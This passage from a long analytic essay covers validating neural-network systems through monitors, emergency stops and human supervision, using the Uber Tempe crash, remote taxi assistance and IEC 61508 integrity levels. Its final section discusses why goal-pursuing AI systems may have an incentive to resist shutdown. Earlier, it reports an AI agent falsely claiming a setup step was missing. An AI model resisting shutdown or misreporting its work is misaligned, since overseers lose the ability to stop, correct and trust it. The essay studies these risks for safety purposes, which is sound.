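If a system has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and its monitor catches every failure but raises one false alarm per 100 hours, there will be 1,000 false alarms for every true one. If the monitor catches only half the failures, there will be 2,000. Even with the monitor that catches every failure, a supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year would see 20 false alarms a year and one true alarm every 50 years on average, with about a 45 percent chance of never seeing a true one in a 40-year career.

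Improving the network raises the ratio of false alarms to true ones. If the network fails a tenth as often and the monitor stays the same, there are 10,000 false alarms for each true one, although the system is safer. To make half the alarms true in the original example, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to one per 100,000 hours. Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then usually misses more real failures.

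Whether the ratio matters depends on what each alarm triggers. By the earlier rule for pressing a stop button, reacting to every alarm is worthwhile on average only if a needless reaction does less than a thousandth of the harm that a justified one prevents. Slowing a freight train for a minute may well meet that condition. Emergency braking on a motorway probably does not, so a car's monitor should start with something milder, such as easing off the accelerator, and brake hard only on stronger evidence. Waiting briefly for confirmation, as the NF-15B's limiter did, also filters out momentary errors, but a vehicle moving at 72 km/h travels 5 metres during a quarter-second wait.

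### Must the monitor be as capable as the network?

Critics can object that a monitor able to recognise every danger would have to solve the network's own task. If engineers could build such a monitor by conventional means, they would not need the network. Otherwise, the monitor must be another neural network, with the same lack of evidence.

For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Sha gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A simple program can go through the fast program's output once to confirm that every item is in order, and use a slow but verified sorting program if it is not. The NF-15B's limiter likewise only had to recognise commands that could break a healthy aircraft, which it could do without being able to fly a damaged one.

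Perception is harder to check, and missed objects are harder to catch than false detections. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested a separate checker for a network that detects railway signals in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*. A conventional program can check a reported signal by looking for the expected shapes and colours in the part of the image the network marked, but a missed signal leaves no marked area, so the checker would have to search the whole image.

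A monitor can still avoid much of the network's task if more false alarms are acceptable. For example, it can brake for a solid object in the car's path without distinguishing a pedestrian from a cyclist. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that ignored the software's changing classifications of the woman might have braked earlier, but it would also have braked for some harmless objects.

The objection is strongest when recognizing a danger requires understanding what something means. For example, a police officer waving traffic back from a flooded underpass is not in the car's path, and the water may look like wet road. A simple rule about distance and speed would miss the danger, and a monitor that understood the gesture would be a learned system that also needed to be validated. An attentive person would probably understand the gesture at once.

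## How well people supervise automated systems

A human supervisor can understand scenes that no automatic monitor would recognise, but only while paying attention, and there is very little to pay attention to when the machine is reliable.

### Three jobs with one name

"Human supervision" can mean three different jobs. In approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person's consent, as when a programmer allows an AI agent to run a command. In watching, the system acts by itself while a person observes and can intervene, as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car. In remote supervision, one person oversees many machines from a distance and usually deals with a machine only when it sends a request for help.

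Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor needs four things to reduce risk:

- causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the harm (a broken stop button provides none),
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to tell that a danger is near and what would avert it,
- self-control, meaning the ability to choose that action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive, and
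- fitting intentions, meaning a real wish to reduce the risk, without conflicting interests.

The table applies these conditions to the three jobs.

| | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | High, since nothing happens without consent | Limited to what the request shows, unless the person investigates | Fades as consent becomes routine | At risk if refusing delays the person's own work |
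| Watching | Limited by reaction time | Good while the person is looking | Hard to keep up, since little happens | At risk if the person takes the blame for needless stops |
| Remote supervision | Depends on the connection and on which commands the machine accepts | Poor for machines that have not asked for help | Hard to keep up between calls | At risk if the employer mainly wants the fleet to keep moving |

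A supervisor who approves requests may know too little to judge them, even though approval looks the safest of the three. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which an AI agent working on software looked for a file in the wrong place, although its earlier search had found the right location. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. Anyone could see that the attempt to read the file had failed. But a supervisor would have needed to know the same code to catch the false report, and someone who approves dozens of requests an hour is unlikely to check that carefully.

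Supervisors can also have the wrong intentions without any ill will. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let some errors pass because they doubt they could justify overruling it.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. This supports Koopman's complaint about supervisors who take the blame for a manufacturer's crash. A supervisor who had no realistic chance to notice a danger or react to it was not responsible for averting it, even if that was part of the job description. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so their conditions are more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for proving it adequate.

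### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case against relying on a person to rescue an automated system. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. Her argument has five steps.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including abnormal conditions.
2. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual.
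3. Skills fade without practice, and automation has taken away the daily practice.
4. The better the automation, the less often the operator takes over, so the more the skills fade.
5. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Bainbridge described several kinds of skill that operators lose. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but after a long period of only monitoring may make it swing above and below the target, as a novice does. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build, so some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A safety driver who looks up to find a person in the road has to form that picture in a second or two.

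Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller may keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little more each hour. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

If a plant installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people, even a skilled operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge recommended that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. A black-box network does not meet that condition because the operator cannot follow its methods.

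The loss of skill matters most for systems that cannot safely stop. Pressing a button to stop a conveyor belt takes little practice, but landing an aircraft after its autopilot has failed takes a great deal. Skill loss matters less where supervisors practise the task elsewhere. People who supervise driverless cars today have usually driven for years, although their successors may not have. But driving experience does not teach people to recognise the mistakes a network makes.

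Bainbridge did not think a person could cover every gap in the automation. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Her view counts against using a supervisor to make up for missing evidence about a fast-moving machine.

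*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents in stronger terms: "Oversight degrades the overseer." This is plausible for a programmer who stops writing code and only approves it, but less convincing for someone who supervises for an hour a day and does the work by hand the rest of the time.

### What happens to attention and judgement

Bainbridge claimed that it is "impossible" for even highly motivated people to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15 percent in the first half hour and about 25 percent after that. "Impossible" is too strong for that task, since people still caught about three quarters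 of the double steps after the first half hour. But Mackworth's double steps came every few minutes, whereas the supervisor of a good network may wait years for a dangerous failure.

People detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail, according to research cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Studies have found this complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system works reliably, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks.

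A supervisor who is paying attention may still trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial by Wang and other researchers (2023), in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Each clinician worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between them mattered less. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

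That figure is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and does not mean that the AI made the clinicians worse. Suppose they would make 200 errors without AI and 110 with it, 50 of them because they followed wrong advice. Automation bias would then account for 45.5 percent of the remaining errors, even though the AI had cut the total by nearly half. The trial does suggest that clinicians are an unreliable safeguard against an AI's mistakes, because they adopt many of them.

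One remedy is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Sterz and colleagues explain that a person who has already seen a system's answer tends to notice evidence that fits it. Making people think about a case first seems to reduce this effect, but they like such systems less. This extra step also takes time, so it may work in a hospital but not in a moving car.

Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. Herrmann notes that needless suspicion adds work and makes the whole system perform worse. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance reduced performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

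### The Tempe crash, second by second

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018 is a well-documented failure of human supervision. The car, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, had one operator behind the wheel. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

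| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
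| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. According to Ladkin, the car braked a fraction of a second before the collision, but the NTSB could not determine whether even the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

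The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it treated objects of unknown type as stationary, so it never detected from Herzberg's steady movement that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

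Automatic braking might still have saved Herzberg. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the braking would have worked. However, a British research centre also recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

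Uber had also restricted its system's braking. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, it would not brake hard merely to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies.

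The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed three weeks of training, covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award a few months earlier.

NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Herzberg came into a driver's normal field of view 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a bend about 74 metres from her. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking, which NTSB subtracted to get 1.9 seconds for seeing her and reacting. The true margin was probably nearer 2.6 seconds, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time.

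An attentive driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could have stopped. But a safety driver also has to decide whether the car will deal with the danger by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and waiting to be sure could have used up most of the one second the driver had to spare.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which made one person its main protection in an emergency. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings to see whether operators were watching the road. Because the operator was deliberately watching a show, the crash is weak evidence of how well a conscientious person could have done the job and stronger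 evidence of Uber's poor safety practices.

### Calling a person when two networks disagree

If people cannot watch everything, designers can try to direct people's attention to the cases that need it. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) proposed running a second, independently trained network beside the first and calling a person whenever the two disagree. This method works even if nobody can see inside the first network.

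One experiment used disagreement between two neural networks to decide which of ImageNet's 50,000 test images to send to a person. The first network had an error rate of 8.0 percent, counting an error when the correct label was not among its five best guesses. The two networks' top guesses differed for 23.3 percent of the images, and when a person settled those cases, the error rate fell to 2.8 percent. Sending the same number of randomly chosen images to a person would have reduced it only to 6.2 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from using disagreement to choose the images.

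Fridman and colleagues assumed that the human supervisor would always be right, and didn't test a real one. If the person got one in ten of the referred images wrong, the overall error rate would be about 5.1 percent instead of 2.8. If the person got more than about 22 percent wrong, the results would be worse than using the first network alone. The networks also agreed on their top guess in about 35 percent of the first network's errors, so the person would not have seen those images.

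A supervisor who receives nearly a quarter of all cases has no trouble staying alert. That workload might be acceptable for a radiologist, but a driver could not respond to so many calls. Fridman and colleagues trained a second network on 420 hours of automated driving by 16 Teslas and compared its steering with that of Tesla's Autopilot. Large differences predicted 90.4 percent of the disengagements that human reviewers had judged challenging. In a disengagement, control passes back to the driver whether or not a crash is close, so the result does not show how many crashes warnings based on these differences would prevent.

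The freight trains that Peleska and colleagues later proposed also respond to disagreement between channels. Sterz and colleagues describe a related approach, conformal prediction, in which the network gives a set of possible answers and the designers choose how often the set must contain the right one, for example 95 percent of the time. If the set for a skin scan contains only "harmless mole", the system can proceed by itself, but if it also contains "melanoma", a doctor chooses between them. For certain tasks, people have made more accurate final decisions when limited to the answers in the set.

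The 95 percent is an average over inputs that resemble those used to calibrate the method. It does not hold for every kind of input, so the system could give "harmless mole" as its only label for an unusual melanoma and never call the doctor. Both methods choose well among the cases that the machine rates as difficult, but a person never sees an error that both networks share or that one network makes confidently.

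### One remote worker for forty cars

Driverless taxi companies also rely on the car's software to trigger requests for human help. Waymo (2026) reported that on 17 February it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer if some were parked. With over 400,000 rides a week, the agents could give each ride less than two minutes on average, even if they were never idle, so they cannot be watching every car continuously.

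Other operators have used far fewer vehicles per remote worker. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. The article takes Waymo's figures as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The figures are fair evidence that the cars seldom ask for help, but they don't show how often the cars make a mistake without asking, which is when an independent supervisor would be most useful.

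Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote staff help the cars. Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry, asked seven American companies, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether 43 cars per agent leaves spare capacity or keeps the agents constantly busy. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 showed that spare capacity can run out when many cars request help at once.

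Most remote staff also have limited control over the car. They advise it, but it steers and brakes itself. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

Markey's office is concerned about delays in the connection. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American staff and 250 milliseconds to its staff in the Philippines, so a round trip to the Philippines takes half a second. Workers take about three times that long to react, so remote staff could not prevent a sudden collision even if the connection had no delay. The delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice.

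Wrong advice can be more serious. The NTSB found that a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The car's software did not correct the worker's mistake, although people often assume that a human and a machine will catch each other's errors.

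A car that can reject its supervisor's advice differs from a machine with an emergency stop, which must override everything else. Designers could combine the two by letting the car reject an instruction to go but ensuring that an instruction to stop always takes effect. The stop instruction would bring the car to a safe place rather than, say, a halt on a level crossing. But a worker who only sees a car after it requests help will seldom be able to give that instruction in time.

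### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, he examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many call for human involvement or discretion. But the evidence suggests that people may supervise automated systems badly, so a rule requiring oversight may make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe. Green wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on that oversight.

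The Tempe crash supports Green's criticism. Uber's operator added no protection, and Uber had partly justified suppressing emergency braking by her presence. This left the car with less automatic protection than an ordinary Volvo of the same model. Uber would still have met a rule that only required a person behind the wheel.

Defenders of human oversight reply that people can supervise much better under the right conditions, which include training. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors during training became better at finding them later. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that regulators in aviation and nuclear power encourage or require recent practice. The paper also describes research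 on a firm that keeps its workers engaged, even though this somewhat reduces current output, because the workers need their skills when the AI fails.

According to Sterz and colleagues, Green argues that the benefits of training are inconsistent. Bainbridge also pointed out that trainers can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, so training for such faults can teach only general strategies.

Employers can also limit the workload. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. That is eight times Bainbridge's limit for effective watching, so the alerts and the second operator probably matter more than the time limit.

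The design of the supervisor's job and screen may also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that supervisors should find their role meaningful and satisfying, and links this to Sterz's conditions of self-control and fitting intentions. Its advice comes from design workshops and research on job design, so researchers would still need to test whether supervisors who follow it catch more failures. Herrmann suggests letting users explore how far they can trust a system. For example, a plant operator with a spare pump ready could ignore a warning that a pump is about to fail and see whether it does. This is a good way to learn about nuisance alarms, but it would be too dangerous with warnings about pedestrians.

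These replies show that supervision can improve, but they do not show that a given supervisor is good enough. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies, and employers could meet part of it by measuring how well their supervisors perform. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring the quality of oversight in practice. A company could insert artificial failures into a supervisor's work and count how many the supervisor catches, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Bainbridge warned that operators would lose trust in a computer that was made to fail more often, but the company could avoid this by revealing each test immediately afterwards.

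Such tests can include only failures that someone has imagined. A supervisor who catches 95 percent of the planted failures may do much worse with kinds of failure that nobody foresaw, which are the main reason for having a person there.

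## What a stop and a supervisor add to the evidence for safety

Once a company has measured how many failures its monitor and its supervisor catch, it can work out how much evidence it still needs about the network itself.

### How often the safeguards may fail

If a network has D dangerous failures per hour, and its safeguards fail to stop a share m of them in time, the system causes harm at the rate

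H = D × m

Suppose testing supports the claim that a network fails dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours, but the tolerable rate of harm is once in 10 million hours. The safeguards may then miss at most one dangerous failure in 1,000.

Under the earlier testing formula, 30,000 hours without a failure are enough to support the claim about the network with 95 percent confidence. Ten units running nonstop would reach that total in about four months. Without safeguards, the developer would have to test for 30 million hours, which would take ten units over 340 years.

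The table shows how far different safeguards bring this network towards the target.

| Safeguards | Dangerous failures not stopped | Harmful failures per 10 million hours (target: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 1,000 |
| A supervisor who catches 90 percent | 10 percent | 100 |
| A monitor that detects 99 percent, with a stop that works 99.9 percent of the time | 1.1 percent | 11 |
| The same monitor and stop, plus a supervisor who catches 90 percent of what the monitor misses | 0.2 percent | 2 |
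| The same, but the supervisor catches only half of what the monitor misses | 0.6 percent | 6 |

With a supervisor alone, the system still misses the target by a factor of 100. A catch rate of 90 percent is not pessimistic, since the HSE typically assumes the same rate for a well-designed system.

The monitor and the stop must both work, and the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.9 percent. Missed detections account for about nine-tenths of the remaining 1.1 percent. Even a perfect stop would only reduce the chance of failure to 1 percent, so a developer gains little from a better brake circuit until the monitor detects more.

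When a supervisor backs up the monitor, only one failure in 1,000 goes undetected. But the supervisor uses the same stop, which also fails one time in 1,000, so the rate of harm is twice the target. If the supervisor had a separate, equally reliable stop, the rate would be about 1.1 times the target.

These figures support the strong reading of "cannot be fully validated without", in which the developer validates the network and its safeguards together. The safeguards do make up for missing evidence, as in the weak reading, since they replace nearly 30 million hours of testing. But the 30,000 hours support the target only while the safeguards stay in place and miss no more than one failure in 1,000. If retraining makes the network fail in ways that the monitor detects less often, m rises and the developer has to measure it again.

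Under either reading, a good enough monitor and stop could meet the target without a supervisor. In this example, a supervisor reduces the harm by a factor of ten at most.

### Failure on demand and integrity levels

Engineers' standard measure for a safeguard that rarely has to act is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. For safeguards that act more than once a year or continuously, IEC 61508 uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. It divides both scales into four safety integrity levels.

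| Integrity level | Failures on demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures (more frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

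The safeguards in the example need a failure rate at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The monitor and stop miss 1.1 percent of failures, which is within the range for level 1, and a supervisor who misses one failure in ten falls just short of level 1. The standard also sets requirements for redundancy and for how engineers design the equipment, so a monitor that contains a neural network would not qualify for level 1 just by catching 99 percent of failures in a trial.

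The number of demands on a safeguard matters as much as its response to each one. *Functional safety* (2015) gives one demand every 10 to 1,000 years as the usual range for industrial safety systems that act only on demand. A network that runs nonstop and fails once in 10,000 hours needs its safeguards about every 14 months. If it replaced a conventional controller that needed a plant's shutdown system once a century, accidents would become nearly 90 times as frequent unless the shutdown system also improved. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, warns of such an increase in demands.

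### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently. The supervisor in the table catches 90 percent of the failures that the monitor misses, but those failures are probably hard to catch. If the supervisor catches only half of them, the rate of harm is six times the target.

A single cause can defeat every layer of protection. If the network, the monitor and a remote supervisor all rely on the same camera, mud on the lens can hide a pedestrian from all three. A shared computer or power supply creates a similar weakness. A supervisor who relies on the monitor may also stop looking at the road when it raises no alarm. If the network can alter the stop's software, one fault could both create the danger and disable the stop.

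Monitors that depend on the network or its training data are especially doubtful. Adelard points out that a detector of unfamiliar inputs must learn what is familiar from the training data, so it raises many of the same doubts as the network. A monitor that relies on the network's confidence in its answer partly checks the network against itself. Adelard advises against using these confidence values in reliability calculations.

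*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models shared causes using the chance that a failure in one channel also affects all the others. Suppose each brake channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and 5 percent of those failures affect every channel. However many channels there are, they will all fail together on at least one demand in 20,000, whereas three independent channels would all fail on only one demand in a billion.

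Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the monitor its own computer and power supply and a different type of sensor. But the difference has to address the particular cause of failure. A second camera from another manufacturer may avoid a shared design fault, but fog will obscure its view as much as the first camera's. Radar may still detect the obstacle.

### How to validate the stop

A stop that nobody has used for years may be broken without anyone knowing. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal hidden faults. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and a test at every interval T finds and repairs them all, then the stop's average probability of failure on demand is about

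PFD ≈ λT/2

A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half the test interval on average, which is why the calculation divides the interval by two. If a stop develops one hidden fault per century, testing it yearly gives a failure rate of one in 200 demands. To reach one in 1,000, engineers would have to test it about every ten weeks.

A full test may be too disruptive to run that often. *Politiques de Tests Partiels & Systèmes de Sécurité* (2010), a French paper, also covers partial tests, which find only some of the faults. In a driverless car, for example, a mechanic might press the button each month and check that the brakes receive the signal. If this finds 90 percent of hidden faults, and a yearly stop from full speed finds the rest, the failure rate is about one in 1,100.

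Maintenance records can make a stop look more reliable than it is. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), which simulates a nuclear plant's protection system, separates the time the system is out of action from the time operators know it is out of action. If a fault arises in March and a test reveals it in November, the operators' figure leaves out eight months without protection.

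Proof tests find broken parts, but a monitor with no broken parts can still fail to detect a danger. To measure how often this happens, testers can inject faults. On a test track, they might freeze the camera image, cut the power to the driving computer, or override the network so that the car holds its speed towards a dummy. Each trial should run from the fault until the car stops, because a correct alarm can still come too late.

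If testers inject about 3,000 failures and the safeguards catch every one, the result shows with 95 percent confidence that the safeguards miss no more than one failure in 1,000. Safeguards are much more practical to test than the network itself, because testers can inject failures instead of waiting millions of hours for the network to fail. The result holds only for failures like the injected ones.

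Testing the supervisor takes longer. To show that a supervisor catches at least 90 percent of failures, a company needs 29 drills without a miss, or about seven months at one a week. To show 99 percent, it needs about 300, or nearly six years. Pooling the results of many supervisors could shorten the test, but it would hide the weak ones. Weekly drills also make failures far more common than they are in real service, so supervisors are probably more alert during testing than they would be after three uneventful years.

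### A dilemma for safeguards

A sceptic can argue that safeguards never validate a network. If verified safeguards keep the system safe whatever the network does, the network needs no validation. If they do not, the network remains as unproven as it was without them.

Some applications do fit the first case. An AI system may adjust the settings of a plant within a range where engineers have shown every combination to be safe, or control a robot that physical barriers keep away from people. AI can also propose designs that conventional software checks before anyone builds them, and if most of the proposals fail, little harm results. NASA's NF-15B tests came close to the first case, because the engineers assumed that the network might issue the worst possible command at any moment.

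Adelard observes that limits of this kind would make even a random number generator safe. The network therefore does not need to be highly reliable, but its developer would still have to show that it is useful. British safety law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so the developer would have to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative.

Emergency stops and monitors are harder to rely on for driverless cars in city traffic, because no conventional monitor recognises every danger there and a sudden stop can cause a crash. The same is true of a network that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera, because its safeguards have no simple way to check what it reports. Adelard sees a similar difficulty with AI that plans long sequences of actions. If nobody can tell beforehand whether a plan is safe, a monitor can only react once the system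 has reached an unsafe state. Adelard expects that AI will not be an option in certain highly critical nuclear applications.

The dilemma leaves out the cases in between, where safeguards lower the standard the network must meet. In the earlier example, they lower it from one failure in 10 million hours to one in 10,000, which testing can support. Driverless freight trains are probably one of these cases, because they can usually stop safely but still need the network to detect people on the track.

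The sceptic can reply that an average catch rate hides the failures that matter most. Suppose the safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 of the failures they were designed for, but cannot recognise 1 percent of the network's dangerous failures. The rate of harm is then 11 times the target, almost entirely because of that 1 percent. Better brakes or more frequent proof tests would hardly reduce it. The network itself would have to keep the unrecognised failures below one in 10 million hours, which is the claim that testing could not support.

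The best argument for a human supervisor concerns this 1 percent. A person who caught nine in ten of these failures would bring the rate of harm down to about twice the target. But drills cannot measure what share of unforeseen failures a supervisor would catch. So although the supervisor may well make the system safer, the company has no sound figure for that benefit to use in its calculation.

### What safety bodies advise

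According to the National Academies report, AI for medical imaging now commonly advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. The report describes this arrangement as generally inconsistent with many approaches to safety-critical systems, in which "compliance should be assured without human intervention" and shown before deployment. This passage describes existing practice and is not a formal recommendation. The practice does not forbid supervisors, but a safety case that follows it has to work without them.

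The National Academies committee recommends that manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving authorities to investigate after accidents. It also wants prior review like that for American research on human subjects. If nobody can show that a black-box network is safe enough by itself, a developer could meet the demand for proof of safety only by putting automatic safeguards around the network or by not using it.

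International standards bodies have so far issued guidance without binding requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside safety functions as well as conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. According to IET, it sets out three options in order of preference:

1. Apply the existing safety standards, at least to the parts of the system that they fit.
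2. Where they do not fit, identify equivalent safety principles and justify the equivalence.
3. If that is impossible, keep the AI away from anything that affects safety, which may mean adding safeguards or human oversight.

Human oversight appears only under the last option, where IET's examples are decision-support tools and offline supervision. Neither requires a person to stop a moving machine within seconds. IET expects that developers will often need a layer of fixed rules to keep the AI within safe limits.

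IET also doubts that testing alone can show that an AI system reaches the integrity levels. This is convincing for the higher levels, but perhaps too strong for the lowest. About 30 fair trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of no more than one in ten, if the developer can show that the trials resemble real use.

Ladkin notes that courts treat such guidance as a sign of what the profession considers good practice, even though it is voluntary. He also finds that TR 5469 does not fit every design. It describes a conventional algorithm that uses an AI model to produce an output such as a prediction, whereas the NF-15B's network changed the commands to the control surfaces. ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. IET gave 2026 as the planned publication date, but the part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial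 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

Adelard's report for the UK's nuclear regulator gives people a larger role. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component itself, so the justification must mainly concern the wider system. An operator can argue that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that other components or people prevent the resulting harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it creates. Adelard doubts that a conventional controller could usually take over the AI's task and expects a person to do so instead.

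Adelard's position differs less from that of the National Academies than it appears to. Adelard considers human mediation of all the AI's decisions, or at least the key ones, the most realistic approach for nuclear sites, but accepts that this may not suit systems that decide quickly. An engineer reviewing a proposed maintenance schedule has hours to check it, while a safety driver has a second or two. Adelard also recommends that researchers develop assurance methods for AI with limited control, such as adjusting a single actuator, before they attempt full autonomy.

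## Whether a learned system will let itself be stopped

Proof tests and injected faults measure how often a stop fails by accident. A system that pursues goals might also interfere with the stop deliberately, and the stop would then be most likely to fail when someone needed it.

### Which systems have a reason to resist

Here, a system pursues a goal if it predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one whose result scores highest. It usually cannot reach its goal after being shut down, so an action that prevents the shutdown tends to score higher, even if the system has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it has been switched off.

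A pedestrian detector does not have this incentive, because it does not compare possible futures and has no action that could affect a switch. Neither does a fixed controller such as cruise control. It has a target speed, but it sets the throttle from the gap between the target and the actual speed, and that calculation does not include the off switch. If either system keeps running after someone presses stop, the stop mechanism is faulty.

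Some systems pursue goals but cannot stop people from switching them off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans its moves but has no information about the people who could switch it off and no way to prevent them. An AI agent that can run commands on a computer may have both the information and the means. Driverless cars are probably somewhere in between. A car's planning software usually chooses between paths, none of which disables the brakes, but if developers retrain it on data from its own drives, it might learn to avoid places where people tend to stop it.

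The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this reasoning considers one goal at a time. Staying on helps a robot fetch coffee, but if the robot also gives weight to people's wishes, obeying a stop may score higher overall. This is correct, so the incentive to resist a stop depends on everything the system has learned to pursue, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

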